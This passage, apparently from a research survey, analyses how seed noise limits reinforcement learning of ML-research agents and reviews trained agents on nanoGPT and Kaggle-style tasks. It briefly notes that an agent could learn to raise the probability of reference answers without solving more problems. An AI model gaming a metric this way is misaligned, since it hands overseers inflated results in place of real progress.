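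The recommender experiments suggest that larger batches are not always worth the extra compute. Doubling the number of requests per update raised the standard method's test score by 0.3 to 0.6 points, but each update took about twice as long. Training with the larger batches took 20 to 23 GPU-hours to reach a score that the original batches reached in 13 to 14. With the total number of samples held fixed, halving the number of requests and generating 16 lists per request instead of eight lowered the score slightly.

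Models trained at two or three times the usual learning rate were ahead for about 750 updates and then fell behind. After 2,000 updates, the validation score was 24.19 at the usual rate and 22.96 at three times that rate. We would expect this if noise limits the learning rate, but the experiment did not isolate noise as the cause.

### Baselines remembered across batches

GRPO's group mean is a noisy estimate of the baseline. With G responses per group, the variance of an unnormalized update is G/(G − 1) times what it would be with a perfectly known baseline. A perfect baseline could therefore reduce the number of runs by at most a fraction 1/G, which is half for groups of two, an eighth for groups of eight and less than 1% for groups of 128.

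*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) replaces the group mean with a running average of rewards for each prompt. The method samples one response, subtracts the average from its reward, then updates the average. It discounts old rewards faster when the policy has changed a lot. It also divides the difference between the reward and the average by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of a small group.

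With Qwen3-8B, this improved the average majority-vote score on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 points over GRPO. Not all of this gain would carry over to research agents, because some of it probably came from avoiding groups with tied pass/fail rewards, and experiment scores hardly ever tie. Xu and Ding also sampled uncertain prompts more often.

A remembered baseline could reduce variance by less than 1% for an agent with 128 proposals on a single prompt. It would be more useful for an agent that works on many codebases and can do only one or two runs on each. A remembered baseline also lets an update proceed without waiting for the slowest run in a group, which made training 4.35 times faster in a simulation of agents with very uneven running times.

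If the agent improves faster than the remembered average adjusts, though, the baseline is too low, which encourages lock-in as Section 5 described.

### The same seed for every choice

If every choice in a group runs with the same seed, part of the noise may be common to all their scores. Subtracting the group mean removes that part. With a correlation of ρ between two choices' scores on the same seed, the variance of their difference is

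2σ²(1 − ρ),

instead of 2σ². A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed, and 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found that scores in a simulated economy were often positively correlated in this way. Without correlation, shared seeds were no better than independent ones. It leaves open how well the method works in other training pipelines.

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas's three runs with the same initial weights differed less from each other than the fully reseeded runs did, which is weak evidence that sharing seeds could help with language models. But these runs all tested the same choice, and shared seeds help only if initial weights that suit one choice also suit the others.

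Some choices break the match between runs that share a seed. Thomas points out that adding biases to the attention layers changes how the program draws its random numbers, so the same seed produces different weights. Many architectural changes would do this unless the code gave each part of the model its own seed.

The agent should also draw a new seed for each group, because a lucky score that recurs in every group acts like the fixed wrong labels in Section 4. Shared seeds also work poorly with remembered baselines, since scores from earlier seeds cannot cancel the current seed's luck.

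Liu and colleagues tested a related kind of pairing by scoring every prompt on the same questions. Drawing new questions at each step instead lowered the average score by 1.4 points. Most of the drop again came from HotpotQA, and the other six tasks lost 0.1 points on average.

### Metrics with less noise

Changing the metric can improve d without extra runs. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy and similar scores with bits per byte, which measures how much probability a model gives to the text of the correct answer. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between wrong and right, whereas bits per byte also records smaller improvements.

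They divided the largest difference between models trained on 25 different datasets by the scatter across the last checkpoints of a run. This ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on the mathematics test GSM8K, from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming test MBPP, and from 10.0 to 31.5 for an average of 30 tasks. The increase for the 30-task average would reduce the number of runs needed about tenfold if seed noise fell by as much as the scatter between checkpoints. That is plausible, since benchmarks with more scatter between checkpoints also had more seed noise.

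Bits per byte also improved decisions between datasets. On the 30-task average, models with 150 million parameters ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as one-billion-parameter models 77.0% of the time with the original metrics and 83.7% of the time with bits per byte. Agreement rose from 46.0% to 76.7% on GSM8K but fell from 73.3% to 72.7% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

Heineman and colleagues define this measure with the same metric for the small and large models, so it does not test whether a small model's bits per byte predicts a large model's accuracy. A research agent could learn to raise the probability of the reference answers without solving more problems.

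Averaging the last few checkpoints also helps and takes little extra compute. For models with 60 million parameters, it raised the agreement on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 70.7%, and averaging the large models' checkpoints too raised it to 71.3%. Averaging removes fluctuations within a run but not the effect of lucky initial weights.

### Stopping weak choices early

An agent can also repeat runs only for choices that still look promising. In successive halving, it tests every choice briefly, drops the worse half, gives the rest more runs, and continues this way until one choice is left. In racing, it drops a choice as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough.

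Early stopping saves the most runs when many ideas are clearly bad. In Section 4's example, the best idea has one close competitor and the other eight are clearly worse. Giving all ten ideas the same number of runs takes about 2,650 runs for 5% error, while an adaptive method needs at least 530 to 615. If all nine competitors are close, the adaptive method needs at least 2,120 runs, a saving of at most 20%.

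Giving more seeds to the leading ideas also helps when picking a winner. Under the assumptions of the 128-run table, an agent could run 64 ideas once each, then run the top eight another eight times each. The expected true improvement is about 0.0020, slightly more than the 0.0018 from the best plan that gives every idea the same number of seeds.

These unequal numbers of seeds can bias a policy-gradient update. If the agent reruns only choices with above-average first scores, averaging in the reruns reduces the effect of good luck but leaves bad luck uncorrected. This lowers the expected score of an average choice by about 0.2σ, as much as the gap in the running example. The scores of two similar choices fall by almost the same amount, so the comparison between them hardly changes. Choices far from the average lose less.

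An agent can also stop training runs early. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) screened settings for a small language model in runs of two, five and ten minutes. Doubling the batch size raised the loss by 0.185 bits per byte after two minutes, 0.082 after five and 0.035 after ten. An agent that judged only two-minute runs would greatly overestimate the harm in longer runs. It would also miss late failures such as HybridNorm's divergence.

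The screen saved runs by varying five settings at once. Across 16 recipes, each setting had its low value in eight and its high value in the other eight, so every run counted towards all five comparisons. Changing one setting at a time would take 48 runs to reach the same precision. Varying them together works well if the effects roughly add up, and in these experiments the interactions were smaller than the main effects.

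Chavarro Polania then repeated all 16 recipes with five seeds, in runs of five and ten minutes. Four of the five settings still had an effect. The fifth, which controls how early the learning rate starts to fall, had seemed to matter in the two-minute runs with one seed, but its effect was now indistinguishable from zero. Chance may be only part of the explanation, because the runs were also longer and the other four effects had shrunk too.

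### Constant factors and the σ²/Δ² law

None of these methods removes Section 4's dependence on σ²/Δ². Shared seeds only replace σ² with σ²(1 − ρ), and a better metric only changes the values of σ and Δ.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound that makes this explicit for scores between 0 and 1. To keep the chance of rejecting a better prompt below δ, it is enough to test both prompts on

(2v + 4Δ/3)/Δ² · log(1/δ)

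questions, where v is the variance of the difference between their scores on one question. With v = 0.25, a gap of 0.05 and δ = 5%, this is about 680 questions. If pairing halves v, the number falls to about 380, but if the gap then shrinks to 0.025, it rises again to about 1,360.

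## Agents trained on the results of machine-learning experiments

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language models on experiment scores, with each score usually based on a single run, and most of the trained agents clearly improved. This would hardly have been possible with the number of runs they used if the typical d had been 0.2. The agents learned mostly from much larger differences, especially the difference between code that runs and code that fails.

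### Average reward and code that runs

Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO on their two tasks. They ran each idea once and gave no reward for failed code. Each update used 128 ideas on the nanoGPT task and 256 on the second task, which is to improve a GRPO program that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics.

The average reward rose on both tasks, over 68 updates on nanoGPT and 40 on the other task. The highest reward in each batch fluctuated without a clear trend. The table's last column is a calculation that assumes every working idea scores as well as the unchanged code.

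| Task | Average reward, start and end | Reward of the unchanged code | Implied share of ideas that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | 0.194 and 0.246 | 0.307 | 63% and 80% |
| Improving GRPO | 0.253 and 0.343 | 0.480 | 53% and 71% |

Si and colleagues describe the nanoGPT result as a fall in average validation loss from 5.150 to 4.066. Each figure is one divided by the average reward, which counts failed ideas as zero, so the figures mostly reflect how many ideas failed.

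Better ideas can explain very little of this rise. When Claude-4.5-Opus proposed 50 ideas for the same task, the best one lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.237, which adds only 0.0017 to the reward. The average reward rose by 0.052, about 30 times as much. If the share of working ideas had stayed at 63%, their average loss would have had to fall to about 2.57 to produce the same rise, but the lowest loss in the paper is 3.1407.

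The claim that more code ran is still an inference, because the paper plots execution rates only for the ideas with the longest and shortest reasoning, and only during the first 20 updates. Ideas with longer reasoning failed more often, and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training. This fits the inference but doesn't show how much the execution rate rose. An initial rate of 63% is also plausible, because 42% to 78% of ideas ran when GPT-5 wrote the code for various other models' ideas.

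Some of the gain may have come from dropping ideas that ran but trained badly. In Si and colleagues' search experiments, the average loss of ideas that changed the algorithm ranged from 3.42 to 3.89, depending on the model that proposed them. If Qwen3-30B's working ideas started at an average loss of about 3.57, then 69% of its ideas would have worked at the start, rather than 63%. Either way, the agent learned to avoid failures but did not learn to beat the existing code.

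Chance does not explain the rise in the average. With 63% of ideas working, the average of a batch of 128 has a standard error of 0.013, almost entirely because the number of failures varies. The rise is about three times the standard error of the difference between two such batches. Seed noise of 0.01 in the loss would change a batch average by less than 0.0001.

### The collapse onto two ideas

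The two most common nanoGPT proposals, swapping a normalization layer and averaging the model's weights, grew from 51 of 128 ideas to 119. This shift could account for the whole rise in average reward. If these proposals worked 82% of the time and all others 50% of the time throughout training, the shift alone would raise the average reward from 0.194 to 0.246.

A difference of that size, about 0.1 in reward, is easy to learn. A single batch of 128 would point towards the safer families more than 99.9% of the time. Differences between working ideas are much harder to detect, because failures add noise to every comparison. Suppose two equally common ideas differ by 0.018 in loss, and both fail 18% of the time for unrelated reasons. The standard deviation of the reward is then about 0.12 and d is about 0.012. One update would favour the better idea 53% of the time. All 68 updates together,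 with 8,704 runs and about 29,000 GPU-hours, would favour it only 71% of the time.

Seed noise is a much smaller obstacle here. Among runs that finish, a loss difference of 0.018 has a d of about 13 with seed noise of 0.0014, as in the speedrun, and 1.8 with seed noise of 0.01. Si and colleagues did not estimate their codebase's seed noise, but at either value a few dozen successful runs would be enough to tell which idea is better. The zeros given to failed code hid this difference.

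The task also resembles the case behind Lattimore's lower bound in Section 5. There is one large gap, between working and failing, and many small ones, so a policy can lock in on one good choice while it is still eliminating bad ones. The favoured families had a 40% share before training, so collapse without noise would also favour them. Without repeated training runs, these explanations are hard to separate from the simplest one, that the two families fail less often.

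Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the GRPO task and stopped each early:

- They added earlier ideas and their results to the prompt, which brought no significant improvement.
- They paid a bonus of up to 0.3 for longer output. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward did not rise. This bonus was about as large as the average reward itself.
- They penalized ideas that resembled those of the previous update. Ideas stayed varied and the reward generally rose, but not markedly faster than in the main run.

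The third result suggests that variety alone is not enough. A more varied policy must still learn which of its working ideas are better, and the penalty does not reduce the noise from failed code.

### Evolutionary search on the same tasks

Si and colleagues' evolutionary search keeps the model's parameters fixed. In each round, some ideas combine or vary earlier ones that beat the original code, and the rest are new. The search ran for ten rounds on each task, with 80 ideas per round on nanoGPT and 50 on the GRPO task.

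On nanoGPT, the best loss fell from 3.255 to 3.1407. That improvement of 0.114 is too large to be luck, because even with seed noise of 0.01, the best of 800 equally good ideas would look only about 0.032 better. Si and colleagues also reran the winning code on eight H100 GPUs, where it reached a loss of 3.28 in 19.7 minutes, while the original took 35.9. On the GRPO task, the best accuracy rose 21 points, from 48.0% to 69.4%. They do not report rerunning that solution, but the gain is probably real too. With seed noise of 4.4 points, as in the Greek fine-tuning experiments of Section 2, the best of 500 equally good ideas would gain only about 13 points by luck.

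The evidence for individual changes is weaker. Si and colleagues list several simple nanoGPT ideas with losses between 3.2386 and 3.2521, which are 0.003 to 0.016 lower than the original code's loss. If seed noise is 0.01, all of these gains are within the range expected from chance among 800 ideas. If it is 0.0014, the largest gain is clearly real, but most of the others are about as large as the best gain expected from chance.

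Search could reach a large total gain because it built on earlier results. The winning nanoGPT idea combined more than a dozen changes, including wider layers, learnable skip connections, a new learning-rate schedule and averaged weights. In the main reinforcement learning runs, by contrast, every proposal started from the original code, so small improvements from different updates never accumulated in one program.

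Noise also does less harm to this kind of search than to a policy update. An idea enters the pool if its single score beats the original code's, so about half of useless ideas would get in by luck. But later rounds test combinations of ideas from the pool, and a useless idea does little harm there unless it makes the code worse. The search also stores every idea with its score, so one lucky result does not make the other ideas less likely to be tried, as it would with a policy update.

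The comparison between search and reinforcement learning is not a fair test of the two methods, because the search used Claude-4.5-Opus, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5, which were much stronger than the Qwen3-30B model used for reinforcement learning. Claude-4.5-Opus kept improving over the rounds, while the other two levelled off early. A cleaner comparison used GPT-5 for both search and independent sampling. With 240 nanoGPT ideas each, search found a better solution, so the earlier results helped it.

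### Small models trained on single competitions

Most other trained agents work on data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, where the choice of method can greatly change the score. MLE-bench is a set of 75 past competitions with human leaderboards, and its Lite version has 22.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 12 competitions. They chose competitions where the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 attempts. An attempt without a valid solution received a reward of −10, plus 0.1 for each step the program finished, such as loading the data. A valid solution received its competition score, generally between −1 and 1. Training used PPO with batches of 128 and took one to three days per competition on eight A100 GPUs.

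The trained model beat its untrained version on all 12 competitions, and it had the best result among the compared models on eight. The untrained version ran inside AIDE, a program that organizes a model's attempts in a tree and saves the best one. Yang and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, so their standard errors show how large the gains are relative to the spread between runs:

| Competition | Untrained, in AIDE | Trained | Gain divided by the larger standard deviation |
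|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf classification (lower is better) | 0.884 | 0.124 | 27 |
| Phrases that express a tweet's sentiment | 0.027 | 0.596 | 18 |
| Requests for free pizza | 0.589 | 0.663 | 4 |
| Tabular data, December 2021 | 0.827 | 0.951 | 1.6 |

This spread is between whole training or search runs, so it is not the seed noise of a single script. But most gains are too large for ordinary seed noise to have hidden them.

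Selection makes the smaller differences less certain. For the trained model, Yang and colleagues report the best test score among 128 final solutions, whereas AIDE saves one solution for evaluation. By Section 6's estimate, picking the best of 128 can add 0.026 by luck if the noise is 0.01. At that noise level, luck could account for the trained model's lead of 0.025 over GPT-4o on the pizza competition. The lead of 0.72 on leaf classification is too large to explain this way.

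Running time biased training toward fast programs. When many programs run in parallel and each result enters training as soon as it arrives, a program that takes ten seconds can contribute ten times as many results as one that takes 100. On the pizza competition, an early version of the agent settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower solutions did better.

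Yang and colleagues therefore multiply each update by the script's running time, which removes this bias on average. The agent still learns less reliably about slow experiments because it gets fewer results from them. In a fixed period, the number of results from a choice is inversely proportional to its running time, so after the correction, the noise in its total contribution grows with the square root of that time. For example, a choice that takes 100 times as long has ten times the noise.

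### AceGRPO and rewards based on rank

*AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 134 competitions and tested it on the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite, none of which were in the training set. Each update took eight starting points and ran eight proposals from each. A starting point could be a new competition, a program with an error, or a working program to improve.

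Their reward depends on a solution's place on the human leaderboard. If it ranks p-th among N, its rank score is s = 1 − p/N, and a failure earns zero. For a program that improves on an earlier one with rank score s₀, the reward is approximately

0.7·s + 0.3·max(0, (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀)).

The share of valid submissions rose from 85% to 100%, and the share of competitions where the agent would have won a medal rose from 27% to 52%. The increase in valid submissions explains only part of the gain in medals, because at the old rate of medals per valid submission, the medal share would have risen to only about 32%. The trained model's first valid submission also won a medal 27% of the time, up from 11%. So unlike the nanoGPT agent, this one seems to have learned to write better solutions as well as working ones.

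Evaluation noise is too small to explain the whole gain. Over three evaluations, the medal share had a standard deviation of 6.4 points before training and 8.6 after it. The 24-point gain is about four standard errors. But the repeated evaluations all used one trained model, and a second training run could have produced a different result.

Some of the smaller comparisons are much less certain. Standard GRPO raised the medal share by 7.6 points, or about five more successes in 66 attempts. Cai and colleagues also compared weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 for the improvement term, and got medal shares of 20%, 37% and 30% after 200 updates. The last two shares differ by about as much as two evaluations of the same model can.

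The improvement term can also reward noise, because a lucky result raises the reward more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. If the earlier program had a rank score of 0.9, each point above it adds 3.7 points of reward and each point below it subtracts only 0.7. Suppose one proposal matches the earlier program on average, with noise of 0.01 in its rank score, and another averages 0.005 worse, with noise of 0.02. The second earns the higher average reward. Cai and colleagues likewise suspect that too much weight on improvement makes the reward sensitive to small, noisy gains.

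Their method for choosing starting points has a similar weakness. It favours starting points whose last eight rewards had a large standard deviation and a low average, without measuring how much of the spread came from random seeds. At the final settings, a starting point with an average reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one whose rewards never vary. In these competitions, much of the spread probably came from failures and poor methods, so the method still helped. Removing it lowered the medal share by 8.8 points in one comparison.

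Over 400 updates, training used 25,600 program runs, or about 190 per competition. By Section 4's bound for two choices, about 190 runs can identify the better one at 5% error only if d is at least 0.33. Pooling evidence across competitions lowers this minimum for general lessons, such as how to validate a model, but not for a choice that suits only one dataset.

### Smaller datasets, tiers and thresholds

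Another way to get enough runs is to make them faster. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 848 artificial training tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each. The average running time fell from 196 seconds to 14.

The number of runs needed grows as σ²/Δ², so a thirteenfold speed-up gives no advantage if it makes the ratio of noise to gap 3.7 times as large. Tiny datasets could well make scores noisier, and the best method for 150 images may not be the best for a million. Zhou and colleagues tested the second risk directly by evaluating on real competitions.

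Their reward has tiers instead of a continuous score. A submission earns 0.3 for being valid, up to 0.6 for passing the median and the three medal thresholds, and 0.1 for using the required format. In one example task, the silver and gold thresholds are scores of 0.55 and 0.68, so solutions that score 0.60 and 0.62 get the same reward.

In GRPO, a group whose rewards are all tied causes no update, so the tiers prevent many updates from pure noise. Noise still causes updates when solutions' true scores lie exactly on a threshold. Each attempt then passes half the time by chance, so with four attempts per group, seven groups in eight contain both passes and failures. Tiers also hide small real improvements, so they suit tasks with large gaps between solutions' scores.

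After training, the 30-billion-parameter model made valid submissions in all 22 competitions, up from 15, and won six medals, up from three. The eight-billion-parameter model went from three medals to five, and the 14-billion-parameter model from four to five. These medal counts come from one evaluation of each competition. Cai and colleagues measured evaluation noise of more than one medal on the same benchmark, for a closely related model, so the individual gains are uncertain. The trained models also mostly did better with other scaffolds, but with AIDE the 30-billion-parameter model won three medals both before and after training.

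Training worked less well when the reward, apart from the 0.1 for format, was given only for reaching the gold threshold. With this reward, the 30-billion-parameter model won three medals and made 19 valid submissions. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the agent reached gold early in training. The easier tiers have larger gaps and give the agent something to learn from in most groups.

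Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MLToolBench*, also used a threshold. Their agents earn a reward of 1 if they improve on a starter program by more than 10% and by at least 0.01, and zero otherwise. If the starter scores 0.60 and the noise is 0.02, an unchanged program passes by luck about once in 740 runs. A real improvement of 0.02 passes only 2% of the time, so the agent can learn almost nothing about improvements of that size.

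The agents learned first from example solutions and then by reinforcement learning on 80 tasks. Success on 25 similar test tasks rose from 24.8% to 52.4% for an eight-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 69.2% for a 35-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning contributed 14 and 25 points of these gains, respectively. Each model made ten attempts per task, or 250 in total, which gives a standard error of about three points if the attempts are independent. As in Cai and colleagues' work, the repeated attempts did not include new training runs.

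Yu and colleagues add a second reward for each tool call, based on how much more probable the call becomes when a copy of the model sees a summary of a known solution. This reward does not depend directly on the noisy final result, and it identifies useful steps within a long attempt. On a separate benchmark, the larger model scored 16.2 after training on the examples alone, 18.1 after reinforcement learning with only the final pass/fail reward, and 24.6 with both rewards. A research agent could use the second reward only on tasks with known solutions, which rules out most new research.

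### The speedrun as a training task

Tian and Yang's work comes closest to the small gaps of current research, because part of it uses the nanoGPT speedrun. On MLE-bench Lite, they compared ordinary PPO with their method, which accounts for each script's running time. After a fixed amount of computing time, their method scored 19.2% higher on average over three repetitions per competition, leaving out the most and least favourable competitions. They averaged the scores of all solutions instead of taking the best, which avoids most selection bias. The gaps could again be large. On one text-classification task, example scripts from the two methods had losses of 0.469 and 0.727.

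For the speedrun, Tian and Yang's four-billion-parameter model proposes a change in words, and GPT-5.6 Terra writes the code. The starting programs are earlier leaderboard records, which Tian and Yang reran on eight A100 GPUs. A run with validation loss L receives a reward of 10 − L. If L is 3.28 or lower, the run receives another 5 points, plus 100 points per unit of loss below 3.28, up to a margin of 0.03. The method then subtracts the time penalty.

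Near the target, this reward depends heavily on luck. A program with a true loss of exactly 3.28 gets the 5-point bonus in half its runs. A real improvement from 3.28 to 3.27 adds about 1 point beyond the bonus, so crossing the threshold by luck adds about five times as much reward as that improvement.

The ordinary PPO agent was rewarded for speed, with each 0.001 of loss below the target worth 20 seconds. If the seed noise was 0.0014, as in the original contest, it added about 28 seconds of noise to each reward. A change that saves ten seconds would have a d of about 0.36 and would be ranked correctly in 60% of single comparisons. Recent records save less than a second on faster hardware, and one run with this reward would almost never be enough to detect such a change.

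At the end of the time budget, the margin below a loss of 3.28 was 85.7% larger with Tian and Yang's method. The absolute difference could still be small, since margins of 0.013 and 0.007 would give the same percentage and differ by only 0.006. A difference of 0.006 is larger than seed noise of 0.0014, but how convincing it is depends on how much the result varies between training runs.

### What the repeated measurements cover

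The table lists the repeats behind the main results of these experiments.

| Source | Reward for failed code | Reward for working code | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 0 | Accuracy, or one divided by the loss | One run per idea |
| Yang and colleagues | −10, plus 0.1 per completed step | Competition score | Three experiments per competition |
| Cai and colleagues | 0 | Leaderboard rank and improvement | Three evaluations of one trained model |
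| Zhou and colleagues | Up to 0.1 for format | Tiers up to 1 | One evaluation per competition |
| Yu and colleagues | 0, apart from the tool-call reward | 1 above a threshold | Ten attempts per task with one trained model |
| Tian and Yang, MLE-bench | −10, minus a charge for time | Score, minus a charge for time | Three repetitions per competition |

These repeats measure how reliably an agent performs, which its users need to know, but they don't measure the seed noise σ. They also cannot show what share of each update came from noise, or how much faster the agent would have learned with cleaner scores. Rerunning a few dozen proposals five times each would give a usable estimate of σ and would take a small fraction of the training compute.

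### Neural architecture search and random search

Reinforcement learning on experiment scores is older than language-model agents. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zoph and Le trained a small network, the controller, to propose designs for other networks. They trained a network from each design on a set of small images and used its validation accuracy to determine the reward. The controller learned by Williams's REINFORCE rule, with a running average of earlier rewards as the baseline. The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs, and the best one came close to the best hand-made networks of the time.

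Zoph and Le also compared their controller with random search on a language task, and the controller found better designs. Later comparisons were less favourable to learned search. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, a successor that needs less compute and also trains its controller by reinforcement learning. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2020), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues found that leading search methods performed about as well on average as picking designs at random. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci found in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2020) that many methods struggled to significantly beat the average random design.

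The small performance gaps between designs explain much of this. By then, researchers had restricted the search to combinations of components already known to work, so even a random design was good and the remaining differences were often comparable to seed noise. Many methods also saved compute by sharing weights between designs, which added a systematic error to the ranking.

Random search is also a useful control for research agents, with the untrained model generating the random proposals. For Si and colleagues' agent, the best reward per batch did not rise over 68 updates, so 8,704 ideas from untrained Qwen3-30B would probably have included one about as good as the best found during training. Yang and colleagues come closer to a full control by comparing their trained model with the same model, untrained, running in AIDE. To isolate the effect of training, the untrained model would need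 the same number of program runs and would also have to be scored by its best test result.
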